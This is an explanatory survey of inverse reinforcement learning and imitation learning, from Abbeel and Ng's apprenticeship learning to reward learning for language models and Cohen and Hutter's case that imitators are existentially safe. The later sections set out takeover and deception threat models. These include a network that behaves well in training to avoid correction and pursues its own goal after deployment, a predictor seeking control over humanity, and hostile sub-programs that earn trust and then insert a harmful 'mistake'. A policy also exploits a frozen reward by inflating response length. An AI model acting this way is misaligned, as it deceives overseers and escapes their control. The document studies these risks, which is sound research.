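Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions carried a hidden reward, and 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the performance of an optimal expert after only a few demonstrations. A simpler program, which copied the expert's action in cells that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Programs that used the expert's typical actions in each region never performed as well. The algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng told it which regions carried rewards, but not the amounts, which suggests that well-chosen features reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

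In the second experiment, one of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them very unsafe. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic, and could use any of three lanes or drive along either side of the road. Fifteen features recorded its position and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection. For collisions, the results were:

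| Driving style | Share of time in collision, demonstrator | Share of time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.01% | -0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | -0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
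| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learned weights have the signs one would hope for. The driver who ignored other cars hit about as many as the fourth driver, but the collision weight learned for that driver is close to zero because staying in the middle lane already accounts for the collisions. Other details fit less well. The demonstrator who tried to hit as many cars as possible spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32% there. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward for any driving style, so they could not measure performance against one. They also caution that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights.

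### Is the inferred reward a goal?

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano argues that what Abbeel and Ng call a reward function is really a classifier. This is easiest to see in the other version of their algorithm, the max-margin method. It chooses weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of data points, solves the same problem. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the classifier would label as the demonstrator's.

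On this reading the method is mimicry, even though it uses a reward and a planner. It reproduces any quirk of the demonstrator that the features can measure, and Christiano says it will never outperform the demonstrator. That is right, give or take $\varepsilon$, for a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. A designer who picks a policy from the list by hand might get one that does slightly better.

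Christiano illustrates how this can go wrong with a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the learning agent can't. The classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. An agent trained on that rule chases stars it will never get and ends with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Abbeel and Ng rule this case out by assuming that the learner can optimise any weighted sum of features as well as the demonstrator can. Christiano would instead have the human inspect the classifier, notice the rule and stop collecting stars. With a linear classifier, the human might only need to look at the coefficients, but Christiano expects the general problem to be much harder.

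### Choosing among the policies that match

The cart's coin toss was one way to approximate the gardener's averages, and many different mixtures can produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's features, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that expresses no preference beyond those the features require. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is

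$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$$

where $f_\zeta$ adds up the features along the path, $\theta$ contains the weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The demonstrator can thus make mistakes without breaking the model.

Training increases a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and reduces it when they contain less. Training stops when the demonstrated and predicted amounts match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies. When actions have predictable outcomes, the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution.

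Another approach assigns probabilities to single actions instead of whole paths, but it can give equally good paths different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model of single actions splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

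They tested the method on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a road network of over 300,000 segments. When the model was given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. It got at least 90% of the route right on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model. The action-by-action model fell between the two on both measures, at 77.3% and 50.4%.

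Like the earlier method, this one needs features. Ziebart and colleagues described each path with 22 hand-chosen quantities, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They could therefore present what the model had learned as a list of penalties, in seconds, for each turn or mile of local road. In the garden, however, the model would make the cart as likely to take a path that crushes the nest as an otherwise identical path around it.

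### A discriminator in place of features

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) removed the short list of features. Its method compares the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. They observed that matching these measures exactly was intractable in large environments, and that methods restricted to weighted sums of chosen features were tractable but could not match exactly without careful tuning.

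Their solution trains two neural networks against each other, the policy and a discriminator. Given a state and an action, the discriminator estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The policy is trained to minimise $\log D(s,a)$, so it is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The discriminator then trains on the policy's new behaviour, and the process repeats. Apart from a term that rewards randomness in the policy, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the method's two aims as removing the restriction to a small set of basis functions and scaling to large problems.

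Ho and Ermon's method could save the nest. If the cart's state includes images from its camera, the discriminator can learn that nests never pass under the wheels in the gardener's recordings, without anyone having to define a nest. If the gardener only works in the morning, it could also learn the length of the shadows. Someone would have to interpret a neural network to find out which of these drives the cost, because the cost function can't be read directly.

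The learned cost may not contain much of a goal to read in any case. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class the method as inverse reinforcement learning, because the method does not recover the reward function. The discriminator's score compares the demonstrator with the current policy. If training succeeds completely, the best possible discriminator outputs one half for everything, so the cost is the same for crushing the nest as for steering around it. Reusing that cost for a new cart would therefore be no help.

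### Language models and the missing reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in the same terms as driving. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), the transition adds the token to that text, and the language model is the policy. Because the transition is known exactly, a developer can generate as many trial responses as the available computing power allows, which satisfies one of Abbeel and Ng's requirements without extra work.

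Sun and van der Schaar point out that developers have to derive the missing reward from human data, because helpfulness and summary quality are hard to write as formulas. The data are usually demonstrations and people's choices between pairs of responses. Their survey focuses on neural reward models, which assign a score to a text. These models don't require a list of features, and they are opaque for the same reason as Ho and Ermon's discriminator.

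*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) returns to a short list of features with a method called PARED, which describes each response by eight numbers. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness by a fixed language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five are the proportions of topics that a statistical method finds in the vocabulary, and the last is length. A logistic discriminator, which converts a weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, learns to tell demonstrations from those of the model being trained. It uses the eight numbers, their squares and the products of each pair, 44 terms in all. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's output.

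The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate discriminator for each audience. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote them. Wiliński and colleagues trained small policies with three or four billion parameters, and refitted the discriminator as each policy changed. Another language model judged the results against the untrained policy's responses, with each pair shown in both orders and inconsistent verdicts left out. Supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text, served as the starting point for three further methods:

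| Training | Win rate, Qwen2.5 3B | Win rate, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Followed by DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on the two ratings, equally weighted | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Followed by PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED improved on fine-tuning for both models, so the demonstrations contained information that cloning had not extracted. The comparison with the two ratings tests whether learning the weights from demonstrations is better than setting them equal. Learning them worked much better for Qwen but much worse for Gemma. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED raised Qwen's win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%.

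The discriminator can also work without further training, by picking the best of 16 responses from a model. Its picks beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 candidates may have been too similar for a larger gain. Another reason may be that much of what the discriminator had learned was how to recognise the author. It ranked a demonstration above a response from the other model about 87% of the time, but this fell to 68% in a control where GPT-5.1 wrote both texts, with and without the instructions used for the demonstrations.

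### Reading, questioning and editing a reward

A failed training run provides the best evidence that a readable reward is useful. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once, froze it, and trained the fine-tuned Qwen model on its score. The average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The frozen discriminator came to rate the policy's responses as more like the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. The reason was visible in its coefficients, which gave length large positive weights for both audiences. When they refitted the discriminator during training, responses stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the frozen version.

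Leaving length out of the features worked about as well. The frozen version reached 83.7% and the refitted version 84.6%, though these figures come from a separate round of judging. The diagnosis depended on having a coefficient labeled "length".

However, length is the easiest of the eight features to understand. The helpfulness rating comes from a neural network with 27 billion parameters, so its coefficient shows how much the rating counts but not what earns a high one. The topics have no names, and their meaning changes from run to run. Even the weights on length are hard to interpret alone, because the discriminator also multiplies length by the two ratings, and for children the product with helpfulness has a coefficient of -4.5. Only the top layer of the reward is legible. Wiliński and colleagues also state that PARED can't recover demonstrated behaviour that the features do not expose,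 as in the bird's nest example.

A machine can also ask people about named features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table, concentrates on keeping it upright, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The recordings can't show whether the distance was unimportant or the person just wasn't attending to it. The robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations, compares this with simulations in which an agent did or did not optimise that feature, and picks out the features that people probably neglected. It then tells the person that it is uncertain about, say, the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the intended reward better than random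 requests or collecting more data. A language model helps select the relevant features, which should reduce the number that designers forget, but the robot still can't ask about a feature that isn't on the list.

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose making the reward separate from the policy, so that people can inspect it, correct it and reuse it with different models. They object that current methods learn the two together, which ties the reward to one policy and means developers have to start again with the next. Their method learns from expert data alone how typical a state is of expert behaviour, then converts this into a reward through an adjustable function. Automated testers search for states with the wrong score, a human expert reviews groups of suspected errors, and each correction has to pass regression tests before it goes into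 use.

Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge a trade-off between ease of editing and generalisation. A reward based on the nearest stored examples is easy to fix, because adding an example changes the reward only near that example, but it struggles with complicated data such as images or text. Deep networks generalise better, but changing one part can damage what they have learned elsewhere.

PARED's length problem is also a difficulty for Malomgré and Simoens's proposal. The problem appeared when the reward stayed fixed while the policy changed, and refitting the reward to the policy's latest behaviour solved it. Malomgré and Simoens want to remove that coupling, so their testers would have to find such a shortcut before a policy learned to exploit it. An unexpected preference for long answers is fairly easy to spot, but their proposal includes no experiments, so there is no evidence yet on how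 well the audits would catch subtler errors, particularly in a reward built on a deep network.

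## How far can copying human behaviour go?

Pure imitation leaves out the reward and copies the gardener's actions directly, usually by behavioural cloning. Like mimicry in Taylor's proposal, it doesn't require anyone to find flower beds or nests in the machine's model. But a copy can drift away from what the person would do, and even a perfect copy is only as able as the person.

### How small errors grow

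Suppose the cloned cart steers slightly wide and ends up with one wheel on the lawn. The gardener never did this, so the recordings contain no example of steering back. The cart's next action is more or less a guess and may take it further onto the lawn. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to a standard assumption of supervised learning, that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions influence its next inputs.

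Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's chance of a mistake per step, measured on the demonstrator's own route, and let each bad step cost at most 1. In the worst case, a single mistake spoils all the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them. A mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, so the expected cost can reach about

$$T \cdot \varepsilon \cdot T = \varepsilon T^2$$

A policy that errs on 0.1% of steps ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) in a 100-step task ($T = 100$) could lose $\varepsilon T^2 = 10$ steps, a tenth of the task. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the policy would lose $\varepsilon T = 0.1$ steps on average.

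A method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, can bring the cost close to the lower figure. It comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the recordings by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the policy act, and have the expert label each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there.
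3. Add these labels to the original data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as saying whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. The cart's training data now include views from the lawn. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with labels from a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with labels from a near-optimal planner.

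DAgger's advantage over cloning depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the cart can roll into a pond, one wrong turn may ruin the rest of the trip even if the gardener takes over immediately, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. The gardener also has to be available while a half-trained cart drives around the garden.

### When recordings alone are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which cloning avoids the quadratic penalty. They changed the training loss. Instead of counting wrong actions, they used the logarithmic loss, which charges the policy $\log(1/p)$ when it gave probability $p$ to the action the demonstrator took. Language models already train on this loss. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

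$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the copy, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $n$ is the number of recordings. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the copy loses at most about 8.5% of the largest possible total. The formula doesn't include the length of the task, so this percentage is the same for any number of steps.

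This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. The copy and the demonstrator are in the same states until the copy first departs from what the demonstrator would do. Foster and colleagues therefore bound the chance that a run contains any departure, and each run that does loses at most $R$. If the error rate per step stayed fixed, that chance would grow with the length of the task and the penalty would be quadratic again. Training on the logarithmic loss limits the chance of a departure over the whole run, which requires more accuracy per step on longer tasks. Longer recordings also contain more steps to learn from.

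The conditions are fairly demanding:

- The demonstrator's policy has to be among the candidates.
- The policy has to use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it learns a separate rule for each step and can earn reward at every step, the quadratic penalty comes back.
- The demonstrator has to be deterministic. For one who acts partly at random, the number of recordings may have to grow with the square of the task's length.

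People don't fit this description very well. A gardener may pass a tree on the left one day and on the right the next, or react to a smell that no camera records. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the copy's performance and the demonstrator's didn't grow with the length of the task, but the demonstrators were trained programs rather than people.

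Copying is harder when actions are continuous, because a robot arm can't reproduce a force exactly in the way that a language model can pick the same word as a person. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems that seem easy to control, where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast. It shows that even in these systems, a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth, deterministic expert can make errors that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

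The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to tell which one it is in. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not imitate the expert. Any policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. If the system may be unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error.

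Some of the remedies were already common in robotics, including action chunking and diffusion policies. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at a time and carries them out before choosing again. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a simulated system they had built to be difficult. Plain cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Sending random commands, or none at all, eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles down if left alone.

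They also proved that plain cloning works when the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites their lower bound as the reason to study chunking and more varied data. But the bound describes a worst case, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions.

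### Copying the wrong cue

Suppose recordings of a driver show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts for many frames, the light predicts braking in the next frame very well. A model cloned from these recordings may therefore learn to brake when the light is on, and never start braking for a pedestrian. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues named this problem causal confusion. Foster and colleagues cite that work among the observed instabilities of cloning, which they think existing theory is often too coarse to explain.

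Causal confusion is a problem for the argument that designers can check predictions without inspecting the machine's reasoning. A cloned driver may learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, rather than when a pedestrian is ahead. It still passes the test, because the light is also visible in the recordings that the designers held back for testing. DAgger-style corrections should expose the mistake. When the copy approaches a pedestrian without slowing down, the light stays off, and a person labels that frame "brake".

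*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, retells an old parable about the same problem. The US army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. All the pictures of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues would like a system to notice that it has never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask about it.

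### Imitators that ask for help

One framework for this is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and answers only when they all agree. When it sees an American tank in sunshine, the hypothesis based on tank type disagrees with the one based on brightness, so the learner asks a person for the label. Under certain conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But Taylor and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct.

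They also consider making a person's advice the whole objective. The system would do whatever a trusted person would have done after some time to think, which they call robust human imitation. They credit Christiano with the argument that a system that optimised this objective correctly would produce an outcome no worse than if the trusted person had had the system's abilities.

It is hard to define a score that always rises as the imitation improves. A careless definition might reward the system for performing brain surgery on the person to find out what they would have done. A discriminator like Ho and Ermon's could provide the score instead, but if it can judge grammar and not content, the system will only learn to produce grammatical answers.

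Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a guarantee for an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help. Earlier theory mostly covered environments that restart after each attempt. Their setting has a single continuous history, so one mistake can lead to completely different events.

Their imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose the cart reaches a fork with two plausible hypotheses about the gardener. One gives 90% to left and 10% to right, and the other gives 20% to left and 80% to right. The cart turns left with 20% probability, turns right with 10% probability, and hands control to the gardener with the remaining 70%.

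To see why this helps, let $p$ be the gardener's real probability of some action and $q$ the probability that the cart asks. If the gardener's real policy is among the plausible hypotheses, the cart takes the action by itself with a probability of at most $p$. The total probability of the action is then at most

$$p + qp = p(1+q)$$

An action that the gardener would almost never take is therefore almost as rare under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for whole events. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the bound limits how likely it can be under the imitator. This holds even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing, and its requests for help quickly become less frequent.

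The method is attractive for opaque systems because it compares only the hypotheses' predictions, so nobody needs to know how any of them represents a flower bed. The argument fails if the gardener's real policy was never among the hypotheses or drops out of the plausible set. The guarantee also doesn't make the demonstrator any safer.

An imitator that never queries a human gives weaker protection. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learners held close to a "base" model that only predicts. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps them close. If a learner settles on an action to which the base model gives one chance in a thousand, the penalty is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, however harmful the action is. A large enough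 reward outweighs that penalty.

A base model that is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person can't entirely rule out that the person would act strangely in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues show that a penalty for departing from such a model can't reliably control an advanced agent. They suggest replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This relies on the imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. One reader of their work points out that this imitator is still computationally intractable and needs approximations.

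### Would a good copy of a person be dangerous?

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, also defend a broader claim that doesn't depend on asking. In the latest version, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), they argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An advanced imitator is probably a good one, and an imitator that did both would be a very poor one because it would be easy to tell apart from any human.

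This argument is weaker about control than about extinction. Perhaps nobody has taken over the world only because nobody could, so the fact that it hasn't happened is little evidence of what a person, or a faithful copy of one, would do if it were easy. People have often seized power on smaller scales. It seems right that few people would accept extinction, but some might, so it matters whom the system copies. The conclusion also doesn't rule out a good deal of harm short of extinction.

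Most of the opposing arguments challenge the premise that the trained system acts in line with its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer their own rewritten versions of six of the arguments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to compute next, so a capable imitator may contain a goal-directed part that makes those decisions. He argues that this part would try to gain control over humanity and its resources, because most goals are easier to achieve with that control.

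Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would have no reason to think its choices affect the outside world, because so far they have only affected the computation that leads to the next prediction. A model limited to that computation fits the past just as well as one in which the choices also affect events on Earth, and it is much simpler. The larger model remains more complex even if the part already knows a lot about Earth, because working out what would happen if it chose differently requires extra machinery to connect its possible actions to the state of one particular computer.

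The reply is persuasive for a system that only ever predicts. But it depends on an informal comparison of complexity and on learning that favours the simpler model. It also wouldn't apply to a system given further training in which its outputs visibly change what it observes next.

Christiano argues that some of AIXI's unreadable programs could be hostile. Some programs that fit the data simulate a universe with intelligent beings in it. Those beings might output correct predictions of human behaviour for a long time to gain a predictor's trust, then output a well-timed "mistake" that serves their own interests. The predictor might give such a program significant weight because beings who promote their own interests are a simple idea.

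According to Cohen and Hutter, such beings would have to pick our world at random from some distribution over worlds worth influencing. A program that samples from that distribution directly makes the same correct predictions without the beings, so it should be simpler. Specifying where in the world the data come from takes the same amount of information either way.

Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will build, and Cohen and Hutter say they have struggled to find out what he now thinks. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can calculate the relevant program lengths. Either way, an imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree would have some protection, because a hostile program making its "mistake" would disagree with any honest hypothesis that was still plausible.

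**Good behaviour during training.** The third argument is about neural networks. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters so that it gives more probability to what people actually did. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network might come to contain an agent with its own goal, which behaves well during training so that its parameters don't change, then pursues its goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter construct the version for imitation themselves because, they note, Hubinger and colleagues argued only that such deception could happen, and used examples about reinforcement learning.

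Their first reply resembles the one to Yudkowsky. An agent that exists because it helps with the current prediction does not need to think of itself as persisting after the next parameter update. Their second reply is that a network of this kind must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the agent only allows that part to run. A component that always allows it to run would do just as well, so training should replace the agent with such a component or put its parameters to better use.

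The second reply is stronger because it describes a pressure that training does exert, but Cohen and Hutter don't call it conclusive. The argument depends on the architecture and is more complicated if the agent and the imitating part share parameters. They argue that training would still gradually remove a double function. How quickly this would happen is an empirical question, and their paper includes no experiments.

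The remaining arguments seem weaker. David Krueger suggested that, for an imitator, "achieve X optimally" might be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain all the data, and nobody has ever behaved optimally in the sense that includes taking over the world to make sure of achieving X. Yudkowsky also argued that a system that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning subroutine only writes a plan into memory, and the plan has no effect unless another part of the system carries it out.

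The last argument, from a story by Gwern Branwen, is that a language model might mistake itself for a fictional superintelligence and continue the plot. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author can describe a takeover of the story's world without knowing how to take over the real one. This rules out a working plan for conquest, but a model imitating a villain could still do smaller harmful things that human authors know how to describe.

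Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators more leniently than systems that plan over long periods. But Cohen and his other co-authors say that the leading language models have already gone beyond pure prediction. The safety argument therefore applies much better to their base models than to the finished products.

### Getting more out of a copy

Even if a perfect copy is safe, it is only as able as its original, and a real copy may well be worse, like Christiano's agent that chased stars it could never collect. Taylor and colleagues doubt that imitation will work efficiently for hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. (A copy can sometimes beat its teacher by leaving out the teacher's mistakes, but then it has to recognise them as mistakes.)

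A copy can do more than its original. If it runs a hundred times faster, it does almost two years of work in a week. A thousand copies can try different approaches to a problem, which helps most when a good answer is easy to recognise, as with the satisfiability puzzle. But the copies share the original's blind spots, so if the original would put away a cup covered in bacteria, they all would too.

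A copy can also think for longer than the person could, but this is hard to test. Designers can compare a day of the copy's work with a day of the person's, but they have no recording of a person thinking about one problem for two hundred years. The longer the copy thinks, the more the result depends on how it behaves in situations that no demonstration covers.

Christiano's iterated amplification is meant to build ability through many steps, each short enough to demonstrate. A person divides a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current imitator and combines the answers. The next imitator learns to reproduce the team's output directly, and the person then works with copies of that imitator. Suppose the first imitator does the equivalent of an hour of human work. If the person spends an hour on each question and consults five copies, the first team does the equivalent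 of $1 + 5 \times 1 = 6$ hours of work, the second does $1 + 5 \times 6 = 31$, and the third does $1 + 5 \times 31 = 156$.

This works only if hard problems break down into parts that a person can handle without understanding the whole. That is plausible for checking a long proof, but less so for a scientific insight that took someone years of immersion in a subject. Errors can also compound, as they do in cloning. If each hour of work has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, there is about a 79% chance that the 156 hours contain at least one. The team would therefore have to use some of its questions to check answers, which should catch random slips more easily than errors that every copy of the same person makes.

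### Imitation as gradual uploading

Some people see a sufficiently good copy as a kind of upload, a digital emulation of a person's mind. The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* starts from the idea that a faster copy of your scanned brain would probably care about you at least a little. The copy would then be a more capable mind aligned with a less capable one. The essay suggests that emulation is essentially the only way to get such alignment, because a person's values may be about as complex as their mind. On this view, any system that successfully learns what someone wants will end up containing something close to an emulation of them.

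Nobody can scan a brain in that much detail yet, so the essay proposes getting gradually closer to an upload through imitation. Its author is less optimistic than Cohen and Hutter, and suspects that imitation with very large neural networks isn't safe by default.

Training a model to copy human behaviour might produce a highly intelligent predictor with aims of its own instead of a plain simulation of a person. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an alien actress who has to predict what you will do and must be smarter than you to manage it. Predicting someone is generally harder than being them, because a simulation of a person produces one action at a time, while a predictor has to give a probability for every action the person might have taken. That could require statistics from many simulated runs.

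The essay answers that this extra difficulty disappears when the available information fully determines the behaviour, because running the simulation once then gives the prediction. It therefore proposes giving the learner neural recordings and other biometric data along with what the person sees and hears. The data would become increasingly out of date as training continued, to stop the learner from reading off decisions the person has already made. The essay also recommends training the learner from scratch instead of starting from a large pretrained model, so that it is unlikely to be much smarter than the person if something goes wrong.

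The biggest obstacle, according to the essay, is that the recorded data would have to capture everything that affects the person from outside, or the learner would have to predict the rest of the world as well. Capturing all of this would require a very carefully constructed environment. The copy must also keep learning as a person does, and running it safely for long would require a better theory of how such learning generalises. One commenter found it hard to share the author's optimism about this, because machine learning has struggled for years with situations unlike the training data.

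Other objections would apply even to a perfect upload. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, points out that uploads are not aligned with people in general because people are not aligned with each other. One commenter gave the example of a charming and almost completely amoral chief executive they had once met. The essay's author would upload a fairly large number of people and have them enforce norms against the bad ones, as people do now. Another commenter thought a fast copy's values would soon drift away from the original's. The author replied that we usually endorse changes in our values, but the commenter suspected we do so mostly because we judge the changes by the values we end up with.

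Competition may be the most practical difficulty. One commenter imagined a company that uses only uploaded people competing with a rival that builds minds from scratch, with room for a million items in working memory. The essay's author thinks regulation could stop the rival, or the uploads could learn to improve themselves safely. But the author expects uploads to use computing power less efficiently than current methods of building AI, probably by more than a constant factor. Faster copies of alignment researchers would therefore be most useful if the more dangerous kinds of AI research paused while they worked.

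## Can a person's goals be told apart from their mistakes?

To do better than the person it learned from, a system has to change some of what the person does, so it needs to know which actions served the person's goals and which were mistakes. Christiano's easy goal inference problem is about whether this is possible under ideal conditions. Suppose we had unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable representation of what that person wants, at least approximately.

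Christiano considers the problem wide open. He thinks it is very hard even for a person making relatively simple decisions in a simple toy universe. The table removes most of the difficulties that imitation faces, since no recordings are missing and no situation is unfamiliar. The remaining difficulty must therefore lie in inferring goals from behaviour.

### Why accuracy leads only to mimicry

Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. The lookup table is already perfectly accurate, so a system that follows it does exactly what the person would do, including putting away the cup covered in bacteria. To do better than the person, the system has to rely on the behaviour model, which determines which entries in the table count as mistakes and therefore what the system should do differently. Christiano therefore considers the model of human error the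 central part of the problem, although existing methods mostly treat error as random noise around good decisions.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model of someone's behaviour. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work would predict 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict every day correctly, but a small error about the plan could push its accuracy below 99%, and training would then favour the model with the wrong goal.

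The better account might predict finer details more accurately, such as which chapters a student revises. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but point to a precedent from language modelling. Linguistic theory suggests that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that predicted text best treated sentences as plain sequences of words.

Studying the brain may not settle the matter either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by what they want. Progress in cognitive science might yield a better answer, but he thinks it's much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

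### Cake or salad

A person in a canteen can have cake or salad, and takes the cake. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of salad | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational lover of cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| A perfectly perverse hater of cake | -1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Someone who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes cake by reflex |

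All three explanations predict cake with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Someone who gave them 98%, 1% and 1% before lunch should keep those probabilities afterwards, even after a thousand more lunches. Changing the menu doesn't help, because if the person takes soup over salad, the perverse explanation still fits with the added assumption that they hate soup more than salad.

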